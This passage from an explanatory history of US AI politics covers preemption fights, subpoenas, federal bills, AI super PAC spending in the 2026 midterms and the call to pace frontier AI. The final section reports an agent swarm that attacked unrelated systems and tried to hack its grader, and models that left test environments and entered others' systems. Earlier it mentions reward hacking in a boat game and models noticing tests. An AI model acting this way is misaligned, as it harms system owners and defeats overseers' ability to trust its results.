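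Opponents mostly went on calling it a ban. *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025), from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy and civil liberties group, later described the provision as one that "would have prevented states from regulating" AI for ten years. That description fits the House text better than Cruz's. But some critics used the stronger language because they feared that loose drafting would also put at risk the $42 billion Congress had already set aside for rural broadband.

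Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, then negotiated a compromise with Cruz that cut the moratorium from ten years to five and exempted certain state laws, according to Inside Privacy. She abandoned it within about a day. She told MeriTalk that the new wording could still let Big Tech "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". Early on 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to adopt her amendment removing the moratorium. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote against.

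The Senate was less opposed to preemption than the margin suggests. Cruz himself voted to strike the provision once he had lost. Blackburn said Congress should not block state laws until it had passed federal laws on children's safety and privacy, which she expected to override state laws.

### The coalition against it

Forty state attorneys general from both parties had written to Congress against the moratorium in May, and 260 legislators from all fifty states did so in June. PBS reported that a majority of Republican governors signed a letter against it led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, once Trump's press secretary. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, campaigned against the provision on his podcast. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, had voted for the House bill and then admitted she hadn't known the moratorium was in it. The Markup (2025) reported that she wrote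 "humans are safe for now" after the Senate vote.

On the safety side, the youth group Encode, which had sponsored SB 1047 under the name Encode Justice, lobbied against the moratorium. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "far too blunt an instrument" in the New York Times. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, one of the main institutions of AI ethics, testified against it in the House. Parents whose children had died after harm online also appealed to senators. One of them, Megan Garcia, who blamed a chatbot for her son's death, said the moratorium would give AI companies "a license to develop and market dangerous products with impunity".

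These people had little in common except their opposition to the provision. Greene talked about federalism and Garcia about one company's product. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank that welcomed the result in StateScoop, didn't want Congress dictating how states protect their residents. They could all oppose the provision without taking a position on whether AI might kill everyone or withdrawing anything they had written about one another in 2023.

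Cruz responded by nutpicking, describing the coalition through its least popular members. He blamed China, Gavin Newsom, a teachers' union leader and "transgender groups and radical left-wing groups". Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1* noted that he left out the Republican governors, attorneys general and state legislators who had also opposed him. His account was unconvincing because a Republican from Tennessee had led the revolt.

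### "A real and mysterious creature"

Anthropic had opposed the moratorium more openly than any other large AI company, and it endorsed SB 53 in September 2025. In October it became the target in the fight over preemption.

On 13 October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who runs its policy work, published *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, an essay he had given as a talk at a conference in Berkeley. It begins with a child who is afraid of shapes in a dark bedroom, turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes on a chair. Clark thought that people looking at AI had turned on the light and found that the shapes were alive. He called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine".

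Clark gave several reasons. The newest models sometimes seemed to notice that they were being tested, and AI had begun to help write the code for its successors. He also recalled a 2016 experiment in which researchers trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The boat learned to circle a lagoon, catching fire and hitting the same targets repeatedly, because that earned more points than finishing the race. He was also optimistic, as the title suggests. He expected the technology to keep improving quickly and thought people could learn to live with it.

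Near the end, he asked companies like his to listen to the public's fears, and asked the public to force those companies to publish what they knew, including data on jobs, children's safety and models that pursue the wrong goals.

David Sacks, an investor who was then Trump's chief adviser on AI, answered on X the next day. "Anthropic is running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering," he wrote. He said the company was "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting start-ups. Two days later he accused it of trying to "backdoor Woke AI" through Democratic states. This charge merged AI safety with AI ethics, much as Andreessen's list of enemies had in 2023.

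Clark told Bloomberg that he found the attack perplexing. Amodei replied at length on 21 October. He listed the ways Anthropic had worked with the administration, including a Defense Department agreement worth up to $200 million, and said the company would prefer one federal standard to many state ones. On the main charge, he pointed out that SB 53 exempted companies with revenue below $500 million a year. He added that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them made no sense.

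### The regulatory capture argument

The economist George Stigler gave the argument its classic form in 1971, when he proposed that industries often seek regulation because they can shape it to keep competitors out. Rules cost roughly the same to follow whatever a company's size. If a law requires $5 million of testing and paperwork a year, a company with $5 billion in revenue spends 0.1 percent of it on compliance, while a company with $20 million spends 25 percent. Officials also depend on large companies for expertise, so those companies help write the details. If the public is frightened enough, legislators will pass the law without asking who gains from it.

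The argument that established AI companies seek regulation to keep out competitors is a serious one, with some evidence behind it. In May 2023 Sam Altman suggested to the Senate that a new agency should license the most powerful models. A licence is the kind of barrier to entry that George Stigler argued established firms seek from regulators. Two years later, with Chinese and open models competing for his customers, Altman agreed with Senator Ted Cruz at another hearing that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". His change of position may reflect new circumstances or new interests, but sceptics have reason to treat executives' warnings with care.

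The argument applies poorly to SB 53, because the law costs the smallest firms almost nothing. Anthropic could still gain in a narrower way, through what economists call raising rivals' costs. It already published a safety framework and reports on its models, so a law that made these compulsory would cost it less than it would cost a competitor that had published little. It could also gain if other states copied the law without the exemption. Both advantages look small compared with the damage from angering the White House.

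Sacks's claim about what caused the state bills is even weaker. StateScoop described hundreds of state bills on privacy, health care, elections, education and the workforce, most of them on subjects Anthropic had not campaigned on. Colorado passed its law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024, more than a year before the essay. Anthropic helped SB 53, but it endorsed the bill only three weeks before Newsom signed it.

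It is harder to tell whether the company is sincere, because it could word a warning the same way whether it believed the warning or just found it useful. Some kinds of evidence would help.

One question is whether people held the belief before it benefited them. Clark and Amodei wrote up the boat experiment together in 2016, when both worked at OpenAI, more than four years before Anthropic existed. They are therefore unlikely to have invented the fear for lobbying, though people can grow more sure of an old belief once it is useful.

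Private documents would be better evidence, as they were against the tobacco companies. If Anthropic's executives were exaggerating, their internal messages should show them treating the danger as small and budgeting accordingly. Nobody has produced such messages. Jacob Coxon described frightened colleagues when he resigned, which suggests the executives were not exaggerating.

A company's position on rules that would hurt it is also evidence of its motives. In 2024 Anthropic asked Wiener to soften SB 1047, in particular to keep the state from punishing companies before any harm occurred. A company using fear to shut out rivals would have had reason to welcome strict rules for expensive models, and a company that put safety above everything might have accepted them too. Anthropic's request looks like that of people who think the danger is real and also want to run a successful business.

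Sacks was a venture capitalist who kept interests in AI companies under government ethics waivers, and he had opposed AI regulation before he took office. His financial interest doesn't prove that he was wrong about the effect of state laws on start-ups.

Knowing anyone's motives would not show whether the danger existed, but events soon provided better evidence. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyberattack abilities. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) reports that officials who had dismissed the national security risks of AI for months then changed their tone markedly. Sacks nevertheless repeated the charge of regulatory capture that autumn, when Amodei called for slower development.

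### OpenAI's subpoenas

Three days before Clark's essay, Nathan Calvin accused OpenAI of intimidation. Calvin, who had helped promote SB 1047, was now the chief lawyer at Encode, a nonprofit with three staff. He wrote that a sheriff's deputy had come to his door as he and his wife sat down to dinner and served him with a subpoena. It demanded his private messages with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees, as well as documents about SB 53 and its possible effect on OpenAI.

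The subpoenas arose from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an early funder of OpenAI, to stop it from becoming a more conventional company. OpenAI had countersued, and it suspected Musk of organizing or paying for some of the groups that opposed its restructuring. NBC News found at least seven nonprofits that had received subpoenas, including the Future of Life Institute, the San Francisco Foundation, the consumer campaign group Ekō and the Midas Project, a small organization that watches AI companies.

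Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote on X that the company was entitled to ask who was funding Encode because Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's attempt to block the restructuring. He said such subpoenas were routine and deputies often delivered them. He also said OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only wanted the state's rules to match those elsewhere.

Calvin replied that Musk did not fund Encode and that OpenAI was using the lawsuit as a pretext. OpenAI also subpoenaed Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, at his home in Oklahoma. The company sought a list of every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public with whom the group had discussed the restructuring. Johnston wrote that if OpenAI had simply asked whether Musk paid for his work, he would have answered "man I wish". He later said the subpoena had made it very hard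 for the group to get insurance.

OpenAI had grounds for some of its questions, since the Musk Foundation had given money to the Future of Life Institute and Encode had chosen to take part in the case. But bank records and a list of donors are enough to answer a question about money. Messages to legislators about a state safety bill have little to do with who funded a brief, and the request for them is the best evidence for Calvin's reading. The request doesn't show what the company's lawyers intended, because they may have copied broad requests from one subpoena to the next, as lawyers often do.

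Answering a broad legal demand takes a group of three people months of work, whatever the intention behind it, and anyone who has written to the group may wonder whether a company will read the message. Some OpenAI staff saw this, including Joshua Achiam, the company's head of mission alignment, who wrote that he was possibly risking his career by saying so, but "this doesn't seem great".

The subpoenas also treated very different critics alike. Ekō campaigns against corporate power of every kind, while the Future of Life Institute worries mostly about human extinction. OpenAI suspected that someone else was behind its critics. Like Sacks, and like the safety commenters who blamed the ethicists' politics, it mistook a connection for a motive.

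### The executive order and the courts

In September 2025 Cruz returned to preemption with an AI plan whose third part promised to prevent a "patchwork" of state rules, as Roll Call (2025) reported. In November House leaders considered adding preemption to the defense bill that Congress passes every year, and Trump backed them the next day, according to the Center for American Progress. This time conservatives objected early. Adams (2025) wrote in the right-wing Daily Signal, in *Congress Could Slip a Major AI Regulation Change Into the NDAA*, that the provision might void many state laws protecting children. On 2 December Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, conceded that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025).

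Trump signed an executive order nine days later. It told the Attorney General to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state laws. It made states with such laws ineligible for part of their federal broadband money. According to DC Journal, the order also asked other agencies to consider similar conditions on their grants.

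An executive order directs the federal government and cannot by itself cancel a state law. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, wrote within days that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws". Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) follows Butler's objections through the next year. The administration's lawyers would have to persuade a judge that each law violated the Constitution or conflicted with an existing federal rule. One of their theories was that state AI laws interfere with trade between states. The Supreme Court had made that harder to argue in 2023, when it let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in small pens, even if the pigs were raised in other states.

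The order left alone state laws on child safety, AI infrastructure and the government's own purchasing, according to Loyola University Chicago's *Trump’s Executive Order Signals Federal Disruption for New State AI Laws*. The child safety exemption removed the objection that had united Blackburn, Garcia and the Daily Signal, but did nothing for people mainly concerned about discrimination or catastrophe. The White House may simply have thought that children deserved protection, but the exemption was also a good way to divide the coalition.

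The first lawsuit challenged a 2024 Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, a cause of the ethics camp. The law required companies to guard against such discrimination in decisions about matters such as jobs and housing. xAI, Musk's AI company, sued in April 2026, and the Justice Department moved to join the suit. The department argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, because it made companies prevent unintentional differences between races and sexes but allowed some discrimination meant to increase diversity (Justice Department). It did not rely on the argument that the law interfered with trade between states. In Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026), Sacks objected to forcing AI models to alter truthful output.

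No judge ruled on these arguments. Both sides asked the court to wait while Colorado reconsidered the law, and a magistrate judge protected companies from penalties in the meantime, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*. On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on giving people notice. EPIC complained that it removed many of the safety and testing requirements. The lawsuit probably hastened the change, but Polis had doubted the original law since he signed it, and the legislature had already postponed it once.

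The administration also used direct political pressure to discourage AI bills by fellow Republicans in Florida and Utah, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026*. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement saying that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with federal regulation. EPIC answered that the commission has no power to preempt state law. By late November 2026 no court had endorsed either the commission's theory or the task force's.

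### What the coalition would accept in exchange

The coalition faced a harder test than the moratorium when members of Congress began to offer federal safety rules in exchange for preemption. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a draft called the Great American AI Act. Developers of the most advanced models would have to disclose their safety practices, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers and work with independent verifiers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. States would lose the power to regulate in the area for three years.

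Safety advocates disagreed about whether this was a good trade. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), one safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought its preemption made it "net-negative as written" and wanted Congress to fix it. The AI Now Institute opposed preemption in *Fight Federal Preemption to Preserve Local and State Authority over AI Regulation*.

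Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the draft and introduced it in July as the FRONTIER Act, with three sponsors from each party. It would let the Commerce Secretary restrict a model that posed an imminent risk of catastrophe, with fines of up to $10 million a day for each violation, according to a summary from Trahan's office (2026). States could not place new obligations on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reports. They could still regulate companies that use AI, protect minors, enforce general laws and set terms for their own purchases. In statements collected by Capitol Releases, the advocate Nat Purser, who had disliked the June draft, called the new bill the strongest AI safety proposal so far.

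The two camps would give up different things under the bill. The three areas are the subject of SB 53 and similar state laws, which the safety camp had spent two years winning. That camp would give up the right to more such laws in return for stronger federal powers. Ethics groups would keep most of the state laws they care about, but the federal powers concern catastrophes, which many of them consider the wrong priority. A safety advocate might reasonably accept the bill and an ethicist reasonably refuse it, even if they understood each other.

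By September, Cruz was negotiating in the Senate with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and John Thune, the majority leader. Their draft would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and let the government block the release of some unsafe models. It would also override state AI laws. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that the senators were still arguing over who should run the safety tests. Fifteen months earlier, Cruz had championed a moratorium that came with no federal rules, and he was now discussing a federal power stronger than anything in SB 53. By the end of the month the talks had stopped. Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the election, according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

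As of early December 2026, Congress had not preempted any state AI laws. The FRONTIER Act was still in committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and Democrats were due to take control of the House in January, after an election on which the AI industry had spent heavily. On 19 November, Trahan proposed turning the bill's preemption into a floor, so that it would override only state laws that protect people less than the federal law does. SB 53 would still apply wherever it was stricter.

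A federal floor, which states could exceed, would suit most of the 2025 coalition but give companies much less uniformity than they wanted. Someone would also have to decide which of two laws protects people more. That is easy if one law requires an incident report within 24 hours and the other within 72. It is much harder if a state requires tests for racial bias and the federal law requires tests for whether a model helps make bioweapons, because the answer depends on which harm one thinks is worse.

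## Super PACs and the 2026 midterm elections

While Congress debated preemption, accelerationists and safety advocates began spending money to influence the 2026 midterms, mostly through super PACs. These political committees may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

### Who paid, and what they wanted

Leading the Future, the accelerationists' main group, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) lists Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, among the group's first backers. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz eventually gave $25 million each, and Brockman and his wife Anna gave $25 million together. The group wanted one national set of AI rules in place of state laws. Its stated mission was to oppose policies that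 "stifle innovation" or help China take the lead in AI, and "those who support that agenda" (Michigan Public, *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress — before Congress reshapes AI*, 2026). One arm, Think Big, backed Democrats, and another, American Mission, backed Republicans.

The founders borrowed their method from Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections. As *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes it, a group raises a very large fund, spends heavily against a few candidates who want rules the industry dislikes, and gives money to allies in both parties. A legislator who has watched a colleague lose may then decide not to introduce a bill, so the threat can work even in races where the group spends nothing.

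The Public First network appeared a few months later to counter Leading the Future. It wanted binding rules for the companies building the most advanced AI. It had an arm for each party, Jobs and Democracy for Democrats and Defending Our Values for Republicans. Anthropic gave $40 million to the network's nonprofit, Public First Action, on condition that none of it went to elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million himself, and some Anthropic researchers gave to the network's super PACs. The condition on Anthropic's gift probably mattered less than it seems, because a nonprofit with $40 million for advocacy can spend its other money on campaigns. According to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), Public First Action passed nearly $10 million to the Democratic arm in the second quarter of 2026.

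Each side could describe its spending as a response to the other. Adam Kovacevich, head of the trade group Chamber of Progress, which had fought SB 1047, thought Leading the Future existed because Anthropic had promoted state AI laws.

The contest was only roughly the proxy war between OpenAI and Anthropic that reporters often described. Brockman was spending his own money, and some OpenAI employees backed the other side. Along with employees of Anthropic and the trading firm Jane Street, they funded Dream NYC, an ally of Public First. In the autumn, anger among OpenAI's staff led Brockman to withdraw a second $25 million donation to Leading the Future.

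Two newer groups attacked candidates for their ties to the industry. Democratic operatives formed Guardrails Alliance in June 2026, with money from tech workers and teachers' unions, and said their goal was "to make AI money politically toxic". Rob Flaherty, who had worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign, and Karthik Ganapathy led Tomorrow Together. Both groups were small. By mid-October Guardrails Alliance had spent $1.2 million against candidates whom Leading the Future supported, and Tomorrow Together had announced $4 million of spending. Gage classes both groups as AI Populists. She found no campaign spending by the ethics camp.

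### The primary in New York's 12th district

Alex Bores, a Democrat in the New York State Assembly, co-wrote the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. The law resembles SB 53, with the same $500 million revenue threshold, and takes effect in January 2027. The Paypers, a trade publication, wrote in November 2026 that developers will have to report critical incidents within 72 hours, much sooner than SB 53 usually requires.

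Bores then ran for Congress in the 12th district, the Manhattan seat that Jerry Nadler was giving up. Democrats almost always win it, so the June 2026 primary would in effect choose the next member. Leading the Future made Bores its first target.

Political Bytes (2026) reported in February that the rival AI groups were advertising in Texas, North Carolina and New York mainly about immigration and health care, which voters cared about more than AI. Leading the Future's advertisements attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company whose software immigration agents use. Bores said he had left Palantir over that work. GZERO Media lists Joe Lonsdale, one of Palantir's founders, among Leading the Future's backers.

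Sledge counted $21.3 million that the two big networks spent for or against Bores, more than two-fifths of their total spending on primaries. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives a higher total, about $19 million for Bores and $8 million against, because it includes more of the groups on his side. Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, spent $10 million supporting another candidate, the assembly member Micah Lasher.

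Lasher won on 23 June with 39% of the vote, and Bores came a close second. In his victory speech Lasher told the AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". His victory was hardly a win for Leading the Future, which had spent $8 million to defeat Bores, another supporter of the RAISE Act. Lasher had co-sponsored the act and supported a moratorium on building data centres, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), and by October he had endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

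Nathan Calvin, the Encode lawyer whom OpenAI had subpoenaed, said Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future attacked him, and argued that the backlash had carried him to within a few thousand votes of winning. But Bores's supporters also outspent Leading the Future by more than two to one, and the effect of the backlash is hard to separate from that of their $19 million. The attacks may instead have cost him those few thousand votes. According to Rogelberg, Lasher had been the favourite anyway.

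The campaign seems to have failed as a warning to other politicians. On the day Bores lost, Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whom the White House had pressed to drop an AI transparency bill, won his state Senate race after campaigning against AI money. Leading the Future did not publicly celebrate Bores's defeat. One of its leaders, Josh Vlasto, said it would keep backing candidates who supported a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails".

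### What happened in November

Leading the Future reported no new donations between July and September, and an aide to Conway said that Conway regretted giving it money. The group had more than $20 million left but avoided close races. It spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act. Hashim and Irwin, whose newsletter Transformer is sympathetic to AI safety, argue that the group had misjudged the public, especially after that year's incidents involving rogue AI systems. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

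On 3 November Leading the Future lost all three general-election races that Gage counts as competitive. Its biggest loss was in South Carolina, where it had backed Senator Darline Graham, a Republican. Her Democratic opponent, the doctor Annie Andrews, ran advertisements calling her "Data Center Darline" and saying she cared more about the president's data centre than about the cost of living. The group also backed two losing Republican candidates for the House, Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina. It won in safe seats and in Florida's 25th district, where accelerationist money supported the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, and safety money supported the Republican through Public First.

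The Democrats backed by Public First won. One was Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047 and SB 53, who won the San Francisco seat left by Nancy Pelosi, an opponent of SB 1047. Of the Republicans the group backed, four lost and only Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won. Ricketts also had help from Fairshake, which spent almost $13.5 million against his opponent.

Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance attacked ten candidates between them, and all ten lost. Tomorrow Together targeted six and Guardrails Alliance targeted five, with Senator Jon Husted of Ohio on both lists.

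These records are weak evidence of how persuasive the money was, because Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and party alone would have predicted nearly all the results for the candidates Gage names. The clearest exceptions are Ricketts, a Republican who survived, and Jimmy Gomez, a Los Angeles Democrat whom Guardrails Alliance helped to defeat. The national swing can't explain Gomez's defeat, but a single race is also weak evidence.

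Candidates' views on AI don't predict who won any better. Alliance for a Better Future, a pro-AI group, spent about $1 million on Mike Rogers, a Republican running for the Senate in Michigan. Rogers, who had said in September that "we must slow down development of AI", lost.

In *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026), Newsweek tried to show that politicians had lost their seats because they supported AI. It rated every member of Congress from 1, a sceptic, to 5, a booster, and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost by the next day were boosters. Without the same figure for Republicans who kept their seats, this doesn't show that boosters were more likely to lose. Republicans tend to side with the industry on data centres, so a bad year for the party would produce many defeated boosters whatever voters thought of AI. *Another Repudiation Election* (2026),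 from the conservative think tank AEI, explains the result more simply, as a rejection of Trump.

Win rates can also overstate a super PAC's influence. CNBC reported earlier in the year that 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won their primaries, with two primaries still to be held. Groups like this put money into races that their candidates will almost certainly win, partly to reward friends. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) separates safe races from competitive ones for Fairshake, which claimed a success rate of about 92%. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

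### Why the published totals differ

Estimates of AI-related spending on the elections range from about $50 million to $250 million, mostly because people counted different things. Leading the Future's own total is for money raised, not spent. In April the group announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

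| Total | Source | What the number includes |
|---|---|---|
| $50.7 million | Sledge | Spending by Leading the Future and Public First, in primaries only |
| $72.3 million | Gage | Spending for or against candidates that AI-focused super PACs had reported by 6 November |
| $79 million | Stan, citing White's tracker | Spending by AI-aligned super PACs on 68 House and Senate seats |
| More than $140 million | Axios | Money that Leading the Future and its affiliates said they had raised by April |
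| $250 million | White | Super PAC spending by the AI and cryptocurrency industries together, of which crypto spent about $170 million |

Gage's figure is the most useful for comparing the camps. It combines $27.9 million from the accelerationist side with $44.4 million from the safety and populist groups. The accelerationists had set out to frighten politicians with their wealth and had announced their fund first, but they were outspent, although they still had money in the bank.

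Even careful totals miss some of the money. Press reports put Leading the Future's spending on Graham at $4.8 million, but Gage found only $3.2 million of it in federal filings. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's reporting, the group also moved more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and a campaign finance watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

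### Do voters divide by party?

Republican and Democratic voters appear to hold similar views on the dangers of AI. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that in September 2026, 63% of Americans thought there was at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Among both Trump voters and Harris voters, 17% thought this was almost certain to happen. In another poll, 60% wanted the country to slow AI down for safety even if China got ahead, the outcome Leading the Future was set up to prevent.

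Newsweek found that Republicans and Democrats in Congress also had similar average scores on safety, jobs, regulation and national security. They differed on data centres, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97.

Voters seem less divided than their representatives, even on data centres. In a Gallup survey in May, seven in ten Americans opposed building one in their own community, a share too large to consist of Democrats alone. On election day, supporters of restricting data centres won 40 of 41 local ballot measures in ten states, almost 20 of them in Ohio. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

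Polls gave different answers on how much AI affected votes, depending on the question asked. In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their decision. But Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, found that only 1% gave AI as the reason for their vote, the lowest of all the options (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). The two findings are compatible, since someone can care a good deal about a nearby data centre and still choose a candidate based on grocery prices. Between June and September, AI rose from 29th to 22nd in the pollster David Shor's rankings of issues, roughly level with crime.

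Party leaders could still turn AI into a partisan subject. Merchant's *A generative election* (2026) notes with approval that Democrats in more than 130 races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres. Climate Power, an environmental group that opposes much of the data centre boom, reported that battleground voters preferred Democrats on AI data centres by 21 points (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge*, 2026). Some Republicans want to compete for the same voters. Sean Spicer, once Trump's press secretary, wrote two days after the election that his party had lost ground on AI safety and had to recover it before 2028 (*Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026*, 2026).

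### Has the quarrel reached voters?

Voters have heard the warnings about extinction, and many have taken them seriously, but there is little sign that they have taken sides in the quarrel. Pollsters asked about AI and its makers but not about "doomers", accelerationists or ethicists, so the polls can't measure mutual dislike among voters (affective polarization). The campaigns did little to spread that dislike, since most of the advertising paid for by the two main networks avoided the subject.

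Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, said voters felt that the world was moving faster and that they had less and less control over it. They were not angry, he said, about any particular thing AI had done. This is closer to what ethics researchers have said about concentrated power than to either theory the super PACs were defending. The ethics camp had spent nothing. The safety groups that advised their allies in 2025 to talk about jobs and children had judged public opinion fairly well.

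Voters did hear about the money from Andrews and the populist groups, who presented an opponent's AI donations as evidence of corruption. Voters can accept that argument without having a view on whether AI will escape human control. If the attack becomes routine, it could hurt Public First as much as Leading the Future, both of which Lasher had already told to go away, because many voters won't distinguish Anthropic's money from Brockman's.

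The winning Democrats have no agreed plan for AI. A party insider quoted in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) said, "It's just various tribes warring in the dark." The piece describes progressives who want moratoriums and taxes to protect workers, moderates who prefer deals between data centres and their neighbours, and others who have adopted the safety camp's demand for independent audits.

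## The call to pace the frontier in 2026

While the super PACs were spending on the midterms, people inside the AI companies began asking for a way to slow the technology down. Accelerationists, safety advocates and critics of corporate power all responded to the same few pages, so their readings can be compared.

### The incidents of the summer

In 2023 the safety camp relied mostly on arguments and forecasts, but by the summer of 2026 it could also point to incidents. The most serious involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes how a swarm of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, attacked computer systems unrelated to their task without being asked to. Agents sacrificed themselves for the group, and the swarm tried to hack the "grader" scoring its work. Nobody was hurt, and the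 economic damage was minimal.

Other companies had milder cases. Anthropic reported four in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other people's systems without permission, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Meta also disclosed an incident. Researchers dispute how much staged tests of AI misbehaviour can prove, but these cases involved real systems outside the tests.

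People could use the Hugging Face incident to support whatever they already believed. An accelerationist could point out that it did little harm. A critic of the industry could blame one careless company, especially after the New York Times reported on 29 September that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (summarized in Basu (2026), *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Amodei rejected both readings. He thought a more capable swarm that acted against its makers' wishes in the same way could have been catastrophic, and that every leading AI company should act as if the incident had happened to it.

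### The employees' letter

On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta among their employers. The signatories, who later numbered 1,171, include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic.

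The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research. If so, AI's abilities might grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. Society might then want "the option to buy time", but no company or country can easily slow down alone while its rivals continue. Nobody has the tools to slow everyone at once, and the signatories asked only that the American government support an international effort to develop them. They didn't specify the tools, though presumably one would be a way to verify that a rival who promised to slow down had done so.

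The employees wanted the ability to slow AI development, but they did not yet ask anyone to use it. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN story carried by ABC7 Los Angeles, missed this distinction in its headline and in its first sentence, which said they were urging the government to slow AI's pace. The story appeared within a day of the letter, so this time the press oversimplified the request before opponents did.

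The signatories' comments also combine concerns usually divided between ethics and safety. Laura Weidinger, known for her research on the ethical and social harms of language models, wrote that a "mindless race" without assurances about governance, safety and the public interest would prevent society from introducing AI deliberately.

### Amodei's two essays

Amodei published his first essay on 12 September. He wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023 because nobody knew what to do with the extra time. Models were then too weak to deceive people or attack computers, he argued, and studying them for such dangers was like studying human psychology through "experiments on bacteria". He thought current models could teach researchers a great deal about what goes wrong.

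He gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps build the next generation even faster. He said this had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. The second was the Hugging Face incident. He worried that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

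Amodei's plan had three steps. First, every leading company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees so they could check its safety promises and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this at once. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law was an obstacle. Third, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, while recognizing how hard it is to verify what those governments do. Amodei thought that even an extra year or two before AI reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time well.

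Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), outlined a law. It would require companies to assess risks, submit to outside tests and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. They would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor, and the government could block risky training. Amodei still opposed a general pause because he thought authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI's benefits were too great to give up, and that companies could build it safely.

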